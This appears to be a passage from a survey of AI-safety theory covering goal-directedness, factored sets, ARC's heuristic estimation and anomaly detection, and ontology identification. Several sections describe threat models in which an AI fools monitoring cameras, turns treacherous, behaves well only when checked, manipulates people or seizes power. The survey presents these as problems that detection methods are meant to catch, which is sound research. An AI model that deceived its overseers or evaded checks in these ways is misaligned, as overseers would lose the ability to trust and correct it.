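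In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a small example of such a distraction. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, walk through mazes to a goal square. When the model needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When they removed the door and left the key, it still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, it took the one with a useless key 67.3% of the time.

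The researchers found this because they had put a key in the maze and counted moves towards it. The success rate alone would not have revealed it. The moves towards the key may reflect a habit learned from games in which keys matter, rather than a goal. Arghal and colleagues also trained probes on the model's activations and recovered a rough map of the maze, including the positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves broadly fit this map. If the probes read the map correctly, comparing moves with it can help distinguish a mistaken belief about the maze from a lack of interest in the goal.

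### Agency depends on a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can test whether something is an agent without first making some choices. They take agency to require a boundary between the system and its surroundings, actions that originate inside it, a goal, and behavior that adapts to what it senses. Whether a system meets each requirement depends on a choice by the observer. For example, an observer may count a stick as part of the person using it. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees seems to have a goal, unless the observer has a rule for excluding trivial goals. They call a full set of these choices a reference frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition and proof for later.

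Kenton and colleagues give an example using their method. An engineer's blueprint determines how a factory makes a thermometer, and that determines whether the thermometer's readings are correct. With all three variables in the diagram, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if a modeler leaves out the blueprint, or the utility if the modeler leaves out correctness instead.

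MEG has the same weakness. A system can get the maximum score just for doing what it does, as with the shopper's exact list of purchases, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would be useless. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) point out that the mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and we can't tell which from its behavior in one maze. If there are two mice, one that walks away from the cheese might be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

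That conclusion seems too strong. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but people who agree on a frame can measure it. All three versions of the thermometer story are true, and someone who knows which variables were included won't be misled. The more serious problem for safety is that an overseer has to choose the variables before knowing the AI's goal, and may leave out the important one.

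MacDermott and colleagues partly address this by proving that if an agent can affect its real target only through certain intermediate variables, its MEG for those variables is at least as high as its MEG for the target. An AI with plans for next week must therefore look at least as goal-directed about the state of the world tomorrow as about next week's, so an overseer doesn't have to guess the final goal. But the intermediate variables have to cover every route to the target, and the overseer has to consider every possible utility function over them. For an AI connected to the internet, that would mean describing a large part of the world.

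### Getting causal order from independence

Kenton and colleagues advise modelers to choose variables that they know how to measure and set, and to make sure that no value of one variable rules out a value of another. This is easy enough when modeling a mouse on ice, but in a learned world model it requires ontology identification. Finding the diagram's arrows is also hard, because it requires interventions that may be impossible or dangerous in the real world.

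Scott Garrabrant's *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021) derives causal order from independence, without interventions. It also considers every variable that one can define from the data, instead of a list that someone supplies. The mouse on the ice gives a small example. Suppose it always chooses right, and an observer records only which square it ends up in and whether it eats:

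| | Eats | Goes hungry |
|---|---|---|
| Right-hand square | 67.5% | 7.5% |
| Left-hand square | 2.5% | 22.5% |

Which square the mouse ends up on and whether it eats are statistically dependent. The mouse ends up on the right 75% of the time and eats 70% of the time, so the first cell of the table would be 52.5% if the two were independent. Standard causal discovery can't determine from these two variables alone which one causes the other, because an arrow in either direction fits the table.

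But the observer can define a third variable, "match", which is true if the mouse is on the right and eats, or is on the left and goes hungry. It is true in 67.5% + 22.5% = 90% of runs. The mouse is on the right and "match" is true in 67.5% of runs, which is exactly 75% × 90%, so "match" is independent of the square. (It is in fact the position of the cheese, which the observer never recorded.)

A finite factored set describes each possible outcome as a combination of basic factors, much as coordinates describe a point. A variable's history is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. One variable comes before another if the other's history contains all of its own. The order then follows:

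1. The square and "match" are independent, so assume that their histories have no factor in common.
2. Anyone who knows "match" and whether the mouse ate can work out the square. Every factor in the square's history must therefore be in the history of "match" or in that of eating.
3. None is in the history of "match", so all of them are in the history of eating. The square therefore comes before eating.
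4. The same argument shows that "match" comes before eating. The history of eating therefore includes factors that the square's history lacks, so the order can't be the other way round.

The first step assumes that the independence isn't a coincidence. Garrabrant proves that two variables share no factor exactly when they are independent under every choice of probabilities for the factors, but an observer sees only one such choice. If the cheese were equally likely to be on either side, the square would also be independent of eating, and the argument would lead to a contradiction.

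In 2024 Garrabrant, Matthias Georg Mayer, Magdalena Wache and others generalized this theory in a paper on factored space models. They wanted to handle variables that are exact functions of others, such as an object's position and the pixels that show it. Causal graphs have trouble with such variables. Suppose a shelf may collapse under a box, and the graph includes the box's mass in kilograms and in pounds. Once we know the mass in one unit, knowing it in the other doesn't help us predict the collapse. If we leave out every arrow that these independences make unnecessary, neither mass has an arrow to the collapse, although the mass matters. In a factored space, the two masses have the same history, and the history of the collapse contains it, so both masses come before the collapse and we don't have to decide which one causes the other.

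The theory doesn't identify which variables are worth using, whereas natural latents are an attempt to do so. There are also too many candidate variables to check one by one, since four outcomes can be grouped in 15 ways and ten outcomes in 115,975.

A factored set also doesn't mark any variable as a decision. Garrabrant has described agents as ways for the future to influence the past. Kenton and colleagues note that their diagrams fit this description, because an arrow runs from the cheese's mechanism back to the policy behind an earlier choice. Finding that arrow still requires moving the cheese and seeing whether the mouse adapts.

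## Explaining neural networks by assuming independence until shown otherwise

Finite factored sets start from independence already observed in data, whereas the Alignment Research Center, the group behind the vault problem, assumes independence as a first guess without checking it. The Center wants to estimate what a neural network will do by analyzing its structure, rather than only by running it on examples and counting the results. It hopes to catch disasters too rare to turn up in a test, and familiar outputs that a network produces for an unusual reason.

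A large network is too complicated for an exact calculation, so researchers need a rule for guessing whatever they haven't worked out and for revising the guess when they learn more.

### A default that arguments can overturn

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, propose such a rule. If nobody knows of a connection between two quantities X and Y, the estimate for the average of their product is the product of their averages:

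E[XY] ≈ E[X] × E[Y]

Suppose a and b are bits inside a program, and each is 1 with probability 0.5. If we presume they are independent, we estimate the probability that both are 1 as 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If we then notice that the program computes b by copying a, the estimate becomes 0.5. The covariance of the two bits is P(a and b) − P(a) × P(b). The presumption of independence sets it to zero until there is an argument for another value, in this case 0.25.

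Mathematicians have long reasoned this way about prime numbers. Near one million, about one number in 14 is prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both are true for about one number in 190. But a large prime x is odd, so x + 2 is odd too, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a random number. Correcting for this and other known dependencies raises the estimate by about 30%, to about one number in 145.

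The same first step estimates that x and x + 1 are both prime once in 190 cases, and implies that there are infinitely many such pairs. But one of the two numbers is always even, so the only pair is 2 and 3. The error is harder to spot in a similar argument, which predicts that a³ + b³ = c³ has solutions in positive whole numbers. It has none, and the reason involves an algebraic identity that generates large solutions from small ones. The probabilities from such arguments account for luck, but not for the possibility that someone has missed a connection.

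### Independence between fixed facts

A randomly chosen number has a real probability of being prime, but whether 1,000,003 is prime is a fixed fact. The textbook definition of independence doesn't help with such facts, just as it doesn't help with the two calculators' sums. The presumption of independence needs a different notion, in which two facts count as independent relative to the arguments someone has considered so far.

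Christiano and colleagues suggest defining this notion through a heuristic estimator. This is a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess. A proof checker, by contrast, stays neutral until it receives a proof. They want the estimator to meet six conditions:

- **Constants:** the estimate for a known number is that number.
- **Linearity:** the estimate for a sum is the sum of the estimates, and likewise for multiples.
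- **Respect for proofs:** given a proof that X is at least zero, the estimate for X is at least zero.
- **Irrelevance:** an irrelevant argument changes nothing.
- **Order:** repeating or rearranging the arguments changes nothing.
- **Presumption of independence:** without a reason to think X and Y are related, the estimate for XY is the product of the two estimates.

In 2022 they knew of no estimator that met all six. Linearity and respect for proofs come into conflict in the most obvious attempt, which keeps track of averages and covariances and presumes that there are no further connections. Suppose three horses each have a one in three chance of winning a race that only one can win. The covariance for each pair is 0 − 1/9 = −1/9. The estimate that all three win is then

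(1/3)³ + 3 × (1/3) × (−1/9) = −2/27

A probability can't be negative, but rounding the answer up to zero breaks linearity. The chance that the first two horses both win is 0, and it must equal the chance that all three win plus the chance that only those two win. The estimator puts the chance that only those two win at 2/27, so after rounding the sum is 2/27 instead of 0. Christiano and colleagues report that their best attempt, which tracks more complicated correlations, often gives probabilities below 0 or above 1.

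Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) examines linearity and respect for proofs in the simpler setting of logic circuits. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the condition that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could predict that its estimates were usually too high, those estimates should already have been lower.

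### Carrying covariances through a circuit

A small circuit shows how the revisions work. Its inputs are three random bits, z₁, z₂ and z₃. Bit s is 1 if z₁ and z₃ differ. The left gate gives 1 if s is 1 and at least one of z₁ and z₂ is 1. The right gate gives 1 if s is 1 and at least one of z₂ and z₃ is 1. The circuit's output is 1 if exactly one of the two gates gives 1, which has probability P(left) + P(right) − 2 × P(both).

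Each gate gives 1 with probability 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. The estimate for the output depends on which connections the estimator has taken into account:

| Connections taken into account | P(both gates give 1) | P(output is 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9/64 | 0.47 |
| Both gates use s | 18/64 | 0.19 |
| Both gates also use z₂ | 20/64 | 0.125 |
| s depends on z₁ and z₃ | 16/64 | 0.25 |

The last row is exactly right. (Christiano and colleagues give an example with the same first estimate and true answer.) The observation about z₂ is correct, but it moves the estimate further from the truth. Christiano and colleagues expect this to happen with any estimator, and they warn that someone who chooses which arguments to present can usually mislead it.

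Neural networks need a version for continuous numbers. Each layer first computes weighted sums of its inputs, then applies a nonlinear function φ to each sum. For the sums, the rule is exact: if Σ is the table of input covariances and W the weights, the new table is WΣWᵀ. For the nonlinear step, covariance propagation treats the sums Zᵢ as normally distributed. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, use the formula

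Cov[φ(Zᵢ), φ(Zⱼ)] = Σₖ (1/k!) × cₖ(i) × cₖ(j) × Cov[Zᵢ, Zⱼ]ᵏ

where k runs over 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the coefficients cₖ depend on φ and on the mean and variance of each sum. Take the common function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and two sums with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.1. The first term is 0.025 and the second is only 0.0008, so the calculation can stop early.

The shortcut fails for a unit's variance, which is its covariance with itself. The first term gives 0.25, but the true value is about 0.34, so the method handles such cases separately. When Wu and colleagues left out this correction and a related one, the error no longer shrank as they made the networks wider. Their full method also tracks connections among three or four units at once, using quantities called cumulants.

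### Familiar outputs for unfamiliar reasons

In the vault problem, people can't tell whether a diamond is safe or an AI has fooled the cameras. Mechanistic anomaly detection is a proposed way to find out without training a reporter to answer questions. Researchers would gather cases where they are sure nobody tampered with anything, and find an explanation of why the cameras keep showing the diamond. That explanation would depend on the diamond staying where it is. If the cameras later showed a diamond for some other reason, the system would raise an alarm. Mark Xu, interviewed by Filan (2023), hopes this could also expose a treacherous turn, when an AI that has behaved well starts to act against people.

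David Matolcsi worked at the Center from October 2023 to January 2025 and left with serious doubts. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi (2025) expects the method to raise false alarms. Suppose a thief sends a swarm of tiny robots, and the AI builds its own swarm to shoot them down. The diamond is safe, but the explanation for its safety is nothing like the earlier ones. The method could also miss a betrayal, because an AI that behaves well only to gain power, and later betrays people to gain power, has arguably acted for the same reason throughout.

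The Center's response to false alarms relies on half-finished tampering looking strange. Suppose an AI fools two cameras in two separate steps. Without one step, one camera would show a diamond and the other an empty vault. If the AI had instead protected the diamond by locking two doors, leaving one open might let a thief in, but both cameras would then show an empty vault.

Matolcsi likes the idea but describes a case where it fails. If a thief attacks both cameras and the AI defends them, removing one defense makes the cameras disagree, so an honest AI looks guilty. He knew of no solution. His criticism has held up well. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* concedes that nobody has turned anomaly detection into a precise conjecture, so the method has no error rates to report, and says ARC has mostly set it aside.

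### Disasters too rare to see in a test

Low probability estimation, which starts from a program that can recognize a disaster, has produced numerical results. Testing an AI on 10,000 inputs can't show whether it causes a disaster once in 100,000 uses or once in a trillion, because it would probably pass either way. Over a billion uses, the first rate would lead to about 10,000 disasters and the second probably to none.

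Knowledge of the AI's structure could separate them. In an example from the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, so the chance of a disaster is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that chance by sampling until disasters occur would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but about 3 million are enough to estimate the probabilities of the three conditions separately.

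Wu and colleagues tried this on networks with random weights and four hidden layers of 256 units each. They ended each network with a threshold that its signal rarely crossed, and gave their method about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. With that many samples, ordinary sampling does worse than guessing zero once the true probability falls below about 1 in 5,700. Their method had a relative error under 30% for events a hundred times rarer than that. It beat every alternative they tested until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

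The Center's first attempts were less successful. Matolcsi's *Low Probability Estimation* (2025) reports that a simple method based on the presumption of independence performed worse than importance sampling, which oversamples inputs likely to cause the event and then corrects for the bias. In a talk called *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton adds that methods that use the network's internals still outperform naive sampling.

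This approach is harder to apply to real inputs than to random ones. Suppose an AI misbehaves only if a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 prompts. If the three are independent, they occur together in one of 125 billion prompts. If the same two prompts have all three properties, the rate is 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. The connection between the properties lies in how people write, so analyzing the network may never reveal it. The Center replied that the estimate needs to be only as good as what the model has learned about such connections. Matolcsi says that after a year at the Center, he didn't understand what this standard means.

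He also cites an old example from Christiano, in which an AI behaves perfectly until it sees the prime factors of a particular 2,048-bit number. Nobody constructing test inputs in advance can give those factors more than a negligible probability, so even a perfect estimate of the danger would be almost zero, and training the AI to lower it further would achieve nothing. According to Matolcsi, the Center accepts this and has no solution yet.

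### Matching what sampling can do

In 2025 the Center adopted a benchmark for all this work, the matching sampling principle. Let M be a network with weights θ that receives a question c and a random input x. The principle holds that for every network design there is an estimator G, and for every choice of weights an explanation π, no longer than the weights up to a constant factor, such that for any tolerance ε:

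1. G takes about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. Averaged over random questions c, its squared error is at most that of 1/ε² random samples:

   E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))]

3. G is mechanistic.

With ε = 0.01, for example, G has time for about 10,000 runs and must be at least as accurate as an average of 10,000 samples. The setup includes random questions because the explanation could otherwise just state the answer.

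"Mechanistic" has no formal definition. Roughly, it means that the estimator G may never assume that behavior it hasn't examined resembles behavior it has. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, a crude argument gives an average output of 0, and the estimator checks 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. An ordinary sampler would estimate the average at about 1. A mechanistic estimator would put it at about 0.0001, because it still assumes an average of 0 for the rest of the 1,048,576 inputs unless it also receives an explanation of the pattern. The Center wants this seemingly perverse answer because it worries about AIs that behave well only when someone is checking.

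The Alignment Research Center argues that an estimator limited in this way need not do worse than sampling. Its example is a circuit with 100 input bits whose average output is 0.49, where a crude argument predicts 0.5. The gap is too large to be luck, so it must have a cause. If parts of the circuit share inputs, the explanation can describe the sharing. If only ten of the bits matter, the explanation can specify which ten, and G can check all 1,024 combinations of them. That takes about a tenth as many evaluations as the 10,000 samples needed to notice the gap.

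Wu and colleagues have proved that their method can be faster than sampling for random networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial functions between them. To reach a squared error of order ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², where n is the number of units in a layer. Their method takes time proportional to n/ε², provided that ε² is no larger than about 1/n².

In experiments with 256 units per layer, Wu and colleagues' best versions were about 1,000 times more accurate than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times more accurate with four, when both used the same number of arithmetic operations. With eight layers, the most elaborate versions began to do worse than sampling. A small share of the operations took up most of the running time, but Wu and colleagues expect better code to fix this.

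The Alignment Research Center also reports methods that compete with sampling for several other random problems, such as estimating the chance that a random logical formula is true. It has opened a public contest with AIcrowd to improve its estimates for random networks.

A presumption of independence is easiest to apply to random weights, because no process has made them depend on one another, but training creates the dependencies that the presumption ignores. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train one small network to imitate another. This worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because their guarantees don't cover partly trained networks. By 2025, the Center had made only partial progress on trained networks, limited to those with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the last set of weights.

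### What an explanation may take for granted

Matolcsi worries most about facts that have no explanation inside a network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because people do, and an explanation of the model has to include this as a brute fact. But it would then also include "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact, and would never reveal that a model was only pretending.

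Christiano replied in 2026 that the Center had changed its approach. It once expected to treat some facts about computations as brute facts too, such as the value of a queen in chess. It now aims to explain everything about a pure computation and to treat only facts about the outside data as brute facts. It prefers facts that take very little to state, such as "Obama follows Barack", to facts like "this model always behaves well", which is about as complicated as the model itself.

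This is a better answer than the Center had when Matolcsi left, because people can test it. If the Center analyzes two chess programs and still can't estimate how often one beats the other, it can't blame the messiness of the world. But nobody has yet shown in a real model that simplicity separates harmless brute facts from dangerous ones.

Dmitry Vaintrob, who spent about three months at the Center, had the more basic objection that it was passing off two unrelated things, logical proof and statistical guesswork, as a single theory. He withdrew this objection in *steelmanning heuristic arguments* because of the no-coincidence principle, the conjecture that any very surprising property of a computation has a reason in the computation's structure.

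For example, suppose a circuit turns 20 input bits into 5 output bits and never produces 00000. The chance that a random function would avoid 00000 on all 1,048,576 inputs is less than 1 in 10^14,000, so there must be a reason, perhaps that the circuit always sets its last output bit to 1. Finding such reasons can take both proofs and statistics, so Vaintrob now thinks a theory combining them is worth looking for.

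He still expects it to fail in general. Gödel's theorems imply that some true statements have no proof, so some surprising behavior may have no reason that anyone can establish. Cryptography can also hide a reason from everyone who lacks a secret key. The Center takes this second problem seriously because most cryptographers believe that someone could scramble a program so that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. It proposes watching a network throughout training and recording each piece of structure as it forms. This would help with structure that becomes unreadable later, but the Center has not yet solved a nontrivial example.

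### The plan in 2026

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* sets out the revised plan:

1. Monitor training to detect structure as it appears in the model.
2. Turn that structure into advice for a mechanistic estimator.
3. Combine the estimator with a description of the inputs to estimate the probability of a disaster.
4. Train the model to lower the estimate.

Researchers can use samples to learn what people ask an AI, because nothing has optimized those questions to deceive anyone, but they cannot use samples to judge the model, because training has optimized it to look good. The Alignment Research Center has spent little time lately on what the model should be aligned to, which the plan's author considers the plan's most neglected part.

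Christiano returned to the Center as executive director in 2026, and Hilton stayed on as vice president of research. Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) describes the plan as a backup. He puts the chance that existing safety methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman at 20–30%. The plan depends on two assumptions. He thinks the first, that everything a computer does has a good explanation, is very likely true. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He gives the Center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. If it fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that this will be clear within 6 to 12 months.

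In the discussion below *Returning to ARC*, Christiano concedes that the Center can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks. If the work succeeded, he says, the explanation of a chess program would be unreadable, and the only sign that the program had stopped trying would be a lower estimate of its chance of winning those games. For a more dangerous AI, one could estimate the chance that investigators would find something horribly wrong, and that estimate should jump when the AI starts to seize power.

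This avoids the need to find "trying" or "power" among the AI's concepts. It doesn't avoid the vault problem entirely, because an AI could take over in a way that no investigation would discover. Christiano suggests asking what an investigation would find if people first shut down every AI at the most revealing moment. This question is about events that may never happen.

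## Which proposals need which notions, and what a solution to each would unlock

The nine families of proposals depend on the four notions to different degrees. In the table, a notion is essential if every version that achieves the family's goal uses it. It is avoidable if someone has described a version without it, and the entry then gives the drawback of that version. "Logical" means that the notion has to apply to fixed computations.

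| Family of proposals | Counterfactuals | Agent detection | Ontology identification | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracles and predictors | Avoidable: some answers must go unread | Absent | Avoidable: only for questions a machine can score | Essential |
| Side-effect penalties | Essential | Avoidable: other people's reactions count against the AI | Avoidable: trivial and serious changes may count alike | Absent |
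| Shutdown | Avoidable: the agent passes up valuable long runs | Avoidable: no guarantee about agents it builds | Avoidable: protects a signal but not the people who send it | Avoidable: same cost as for counterfactuals |
| Highly reliable agent designs | Essential (logical) | Absent | Avoidable: leaves open what the goal refers to | Essential (logical) |
| Getting an AI to report what it knows | Absent | Absent | Essential | Absent |
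| Concepts shared by humans and AIs | Absent | Essential | Essential | Essential |
| Locating a person in a model | Essential | Avoidable: the AI relies on one imagined person's answer | Essential | Avoidable: designers need another way to find the person |
| Causal diagrams | Essential | Avoidable: designers label the agents by hand | Avoidable: designers choose the variables by hand | Avoidable: needs experiments, which may be dangerous |
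| Estimates that presume independence | Absent | Absent | Avoidable: only for disasters a program can recognize | Essential (logical) |

Some of these entries are debatable. A side-effect penalty can avoid counterfactuals by comparing the world with its starting state, but the agent then takes away the diner's sushi to keep it from being eaten. Overman and Bayati's overseers can also do without counterfactuals, but only for harms that someone recognizes afterwards. Neither version does everything the original penalty was meant to do, so the entry for counterfactuals is "essential".

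For oracles, the random draw replaces a counterfactual with a requirement of independence, and some of the shutdown designs make the same trade.

Retargeting the search needs only part of agent detection, because researchers have to find a search process inside the AI rather than a whole agent. Nobody has a general rule for finding either. For the last row, Christiano suggests asking what investigators would find if people shut down every AI. This would cover more disasters, but it also requires a counterfactual.

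### Solving one notion at a time

A satisfactory theory of counterfactuals, including logical ones, would let researchers write down a decision rule for an agent that knows its own program, because "choose the output with the best consequences" would have a definite meaning. The rule might still take far too much computation to use, and developers who train a neural network can't install a decision rule in it.

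Side-effect penalties would gain little from such a theory. They need only ordinary interventions, which Pearl's method already handles once someone supplies a causal graph. They still lack a way to tell which changes matter and which events are other people's choices. The shutdown designs are in a similar position. The meaning of do(no press) is clear enough, but under that intervention, people who find that their button doesn't work may resort to bombs instead.

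A general method for detecting agents would let PreDCA list the possible users in its model. Side-effect penalties could separate an AI's effects from those of people, and researchers could state a shutdown design's requirement about newly built agents. PreDCA would still need a way to represent the user following a different policy, and to express the user's goal in the model's variables.

Even perfect agent detection would not distinguish advice from manipulation. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026) examines defining an agent as something whose results are easier to predict than its actions. A person whom an AI has brainwashed into wanting paperclips, and who then carries out a clever plan to make them, is still an agent by this definition.

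Penalizing the AI for changing what people want doesn't help either, because learning a plain fact can change what someone wants. An AI that didn't care what people ended up believing would have no reason to manipulate them, but it would be a poor teacher, since good teachers notice confusion and try to clear it up. The essay concludes that manipulation may have no exact definition. People's idea of manipulation assumes that their choices have no earlier cause, which makes less sense the better an AI can predict those choices.

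Ontology identification would unlock the most, since it is the only notion that every family of proposals either needs or gives something up to avoid. With a solution, researchers could specify an honest reporter for the vault, give an AI a goal about diamonds that survives new physics, and weight side effects by what people care about. In *The Plan*, Wentworth hopes for a "pragmascope", an instrument that would measure which structures in an environment many different minds would treat as things. It would train a network on the environment, find the internal structures that a future theorem links to natural abstractions, and translate them into a form people can read. Someone would still have to choose the AI's goal and get the AI to pursue it.

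All of this assumes that a translation exists. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth gives a 10–20% chance to the view he attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky, that AIs will think in fundamentally alien concepts. In the extreme case, a faithful translation of a human concept would be too long to fit in the AI. We then could not get the AI to follow instructions reliably or read its thoughts with any confidence.

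Yudkowsky replies that he would not be surprised if an AI had the concept of an electron, but he expects its concepts to differ more from ours when they depend on the mind that uses them. For example, an AI that never experiences effort may have no notion of "easy to understand". He thinks human values and corrigibility are mostly concepts of this kind. A commenter answers that an AI has to represent people's values to predict people. That seems right, but a method tested on diamonds and trees has not yet been tested on the hardest concepts.

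Logical independence is the kind of independence that still lacks a good definition. With one, the Alignment Research Center would know what its estimator should presume, and functional decision theory could specify which calculations depend on the agent's choice. The Center would still need explanations that take no more compute to find than the network took to train. Oracle designers would gain almost nothing, since a firm that knows its oracle's answers are tied to a rival's still can't make the rival share a random draw.

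### Defining one notion through another

Several proposals define one of these notions in terms of another. The natural latents proposal defines shared concepts through conditional independence. Kenton and colleagues define agents through interventions, which require a causal order. Garrabrant uses factored sets to derive causal order from independence. If all three worked, both concepts and agents would be definable in terms of statistical independence, which already has a precise definition.

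This chain isn't circular, but it needs a starting choice of parts or variables. Finding natural latents requires someone to divide the world into parts, and Kenton and colleagues' method requires variables that an experimenter can set. Garrabrant's method needs no such list, but it gives no guidance on which of the many possible variables to use. So part of the ontology problem remains in choosing the inputs. The reduction is still progress, because picking out two regions of a gas is much easier than defining temperature.

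Natural latents are also fragile, because two agents with nearly identical predictions can have very different ones. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives an example. In one distribution, two parts of the world are identical strings of a million random bits, so the natural latent is the whole string. In another, the two strings are independent. If two agents' models mix these distributions in slightly different ways, the agents can agree almost perfectly in their predictions but have very different natural latents.

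Defining agents and finding concepts depend on each other in one respect. Wentworth suspects that the obvious definitions of an agent are too loose because they don't require its world model to contain variables that correspond to things around it. Explaining what "correspond" means is the pointers problem. But the concepts an AI should care about are those in some person's model, so researchers have to find the person before they can find the concepts. Natural latents offer a way out because their definition doesn't mention any particular mind.

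Wentworth wants a function that takes a low-level physics simulation and determines whether anything in it, such as a bacterium, reliably copies itself. He estimates that about 80% of the difficulty is in defining what makes one thing a copy of another, since real copies never match atom for atom. This is a question about concepts, so agent detection probably depends more on ontology identification than the other way round, which suggests starting with ontology identification.

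The definitions of logical counterfactuals and logical independence are more directly circular. To imagine a program giving a different output, one must change everything that depends on the output and leave the rest alone. But "depends on the output" seems to mean "would have been different if the output had been different". The Alignment Research Center's presumption of independence avoids this circularity by replacing the missing definition with a rule for revising beliefs.

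### Why small errors can be harmless or fatal

Wentworth gives the main argument for formal definitions in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022). The argument starts from Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people optimize for it. In his example, Soviet planners reward a factory for the number of nails it makes, and it makes huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The planners then reward it for weight, and it makes a few heavy lumps of steel.

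People often take this to mean that any imperfect objective leads to disaster. *The Plan* argues that it doesn't. Let U(x) be the true value of an outcome x and V(x) the value the AI's objective assigns to it, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. Let a be the outcome the AI chooses because V is highest there, and b the outcome that is really best. Then

U(a) ≥ V(a) − ε ≥ V(b) − ε ≥ U(b) − 2ε

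so the AI loses at most 2ε. Suppose the best plan is worth 100, another is worth 96, and ε is 3. The objective might score them at 97 and 99, in which case the AI picks the wrong plan and loses 4, which is within the limit of 6.

The condition has to hold for every outcome the AI might choose. The number of nails a factory makes is a fair guide to its usefulness when the nails are ordinary, but not when they are tiny. Suppose that one plan in a million scores very high on the objective but is terrible. An AI that considers 100 random plans has a 0.01% chance of finding such a plan. An AI that considers ten million will almost certainly find one, and will choose it because of its high score.

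Wentworth wants definitions that hold up under this kind of search, and he calls them "True Names". His example is an engineer who wants to stop a device from leaking secrets by radio. If the engineer only ensures that the radio signal has zero correlation with the secret, an adversary may still learn something. For instance, if the secret is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the signal is its square, the correlation is zero, but the signal reveals whether the secret is 0, about 0.92 bits of information. If the engineer instead requires zero mutual information, no analysis of the signal can reveal anything about the secret.

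Zero mutual information is equivalent to statistical independence, so at least one of the four primitives has a True Name. Wentworth lists counterfactuals, goals and abstraction among the concepts that still need one.

The example shows that such definitions can exist, but a precise formula can still be bad. Armstrong and Levinstein's largest-difference penalty was precise, yet it assigned almost no penalty to human extinction. A formal definition protects people only if it captures what they meant in every case the search can reach, and checking that it does takes most of the effort.

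Training doesn't provide the guarantee either, because it shows only that an AI's errors are small on average over familiar cases, and the ε argument requires them to be small everywhere.

### Can trained systems do without definitions?

People can solve some problems without a theory. Wentworth acknowledges that competition and reputation gave people good nails long before economists could describe markets mathematically, and that the one-time pad, a way of encrypting messages, seemed obviously secure before anyone could prove it. But he argues that people also got markets and encryption badly wrong many times because they couldn't tell which parts mattered.

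In a December 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, argued that even an AI with alien concepts need not be catastrophic. Image classifiers do well on most new pictures, even though someone can doctor a picture of a gorilla so that a classifier labels it a school bus. An AI that behaves strangely on some inputs is dangerous only if it does so on the inputs that matter and in a way that gives it power. Carlsmith thinks the demand for perfect values comes from imagining an AI that will rule the world. He would rather build AIs that follow instructions safely and help people handle what comes next.

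He also distinguishes between optimizing for a concept and using it to rule out actions. An AI that looks for the most honest possible action pushes its idea of honesty to an extreme. If it only rejects dishonest actions, a slightly wrong idea of honesty may do no more harm than the differences between honest people.

An audience member objected that future AIs may do much more searching, and that searches find the unusual options on which similar minds disagree. Carlsmith agreed that this is a reason to worry. He added that an AI with long-term goals might search for ways around its own prohibitions, so the prohibitions would have to cover enough of the nearby options, which he doesn't think is clearly very hard.

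More recent evidence shows that developers can reduce failures such as deception without formally defining them. In August 2026, Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science Blog that AI agents working as researchers had found training methods that reduced ten common failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. The agents' methods beat ideas from experienced researchers, preserved the models' abilities, and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger.

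The results are impressive, but the agents were improving scores on failures that people already know how to measure. People don't yet know how to measure the failures in the vault problem or in a search of ten million plans. The case for doing without definitions is therefore strong for assistants whose work people can check, but much weaker for systems that search hard for plans nobody can evaluate.

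If manipulation has no exact definition, as *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc.* suggests, then Wentworth's program can't succeed for that concept. The AI could instead learn people's overall sense of which interactions are good or bad. The essay objects that an AI with long-term goals could gradually change that sense, so it wouldn't provide the fixed standard that a definition was supposed to provide.

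### Conjectures for AI provers

AI has become very good at mathematics, so it matters which of these problems are already mathematical. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had found a counterexample to a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. Quanta Magazine called it the first historically significant proof from an AI model. In July, *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) described AI's remarkable success on well-defined problems but fundamental limits in frontier research. AI provers have become much stronger since then, mostly on questions that somebody had already stated.

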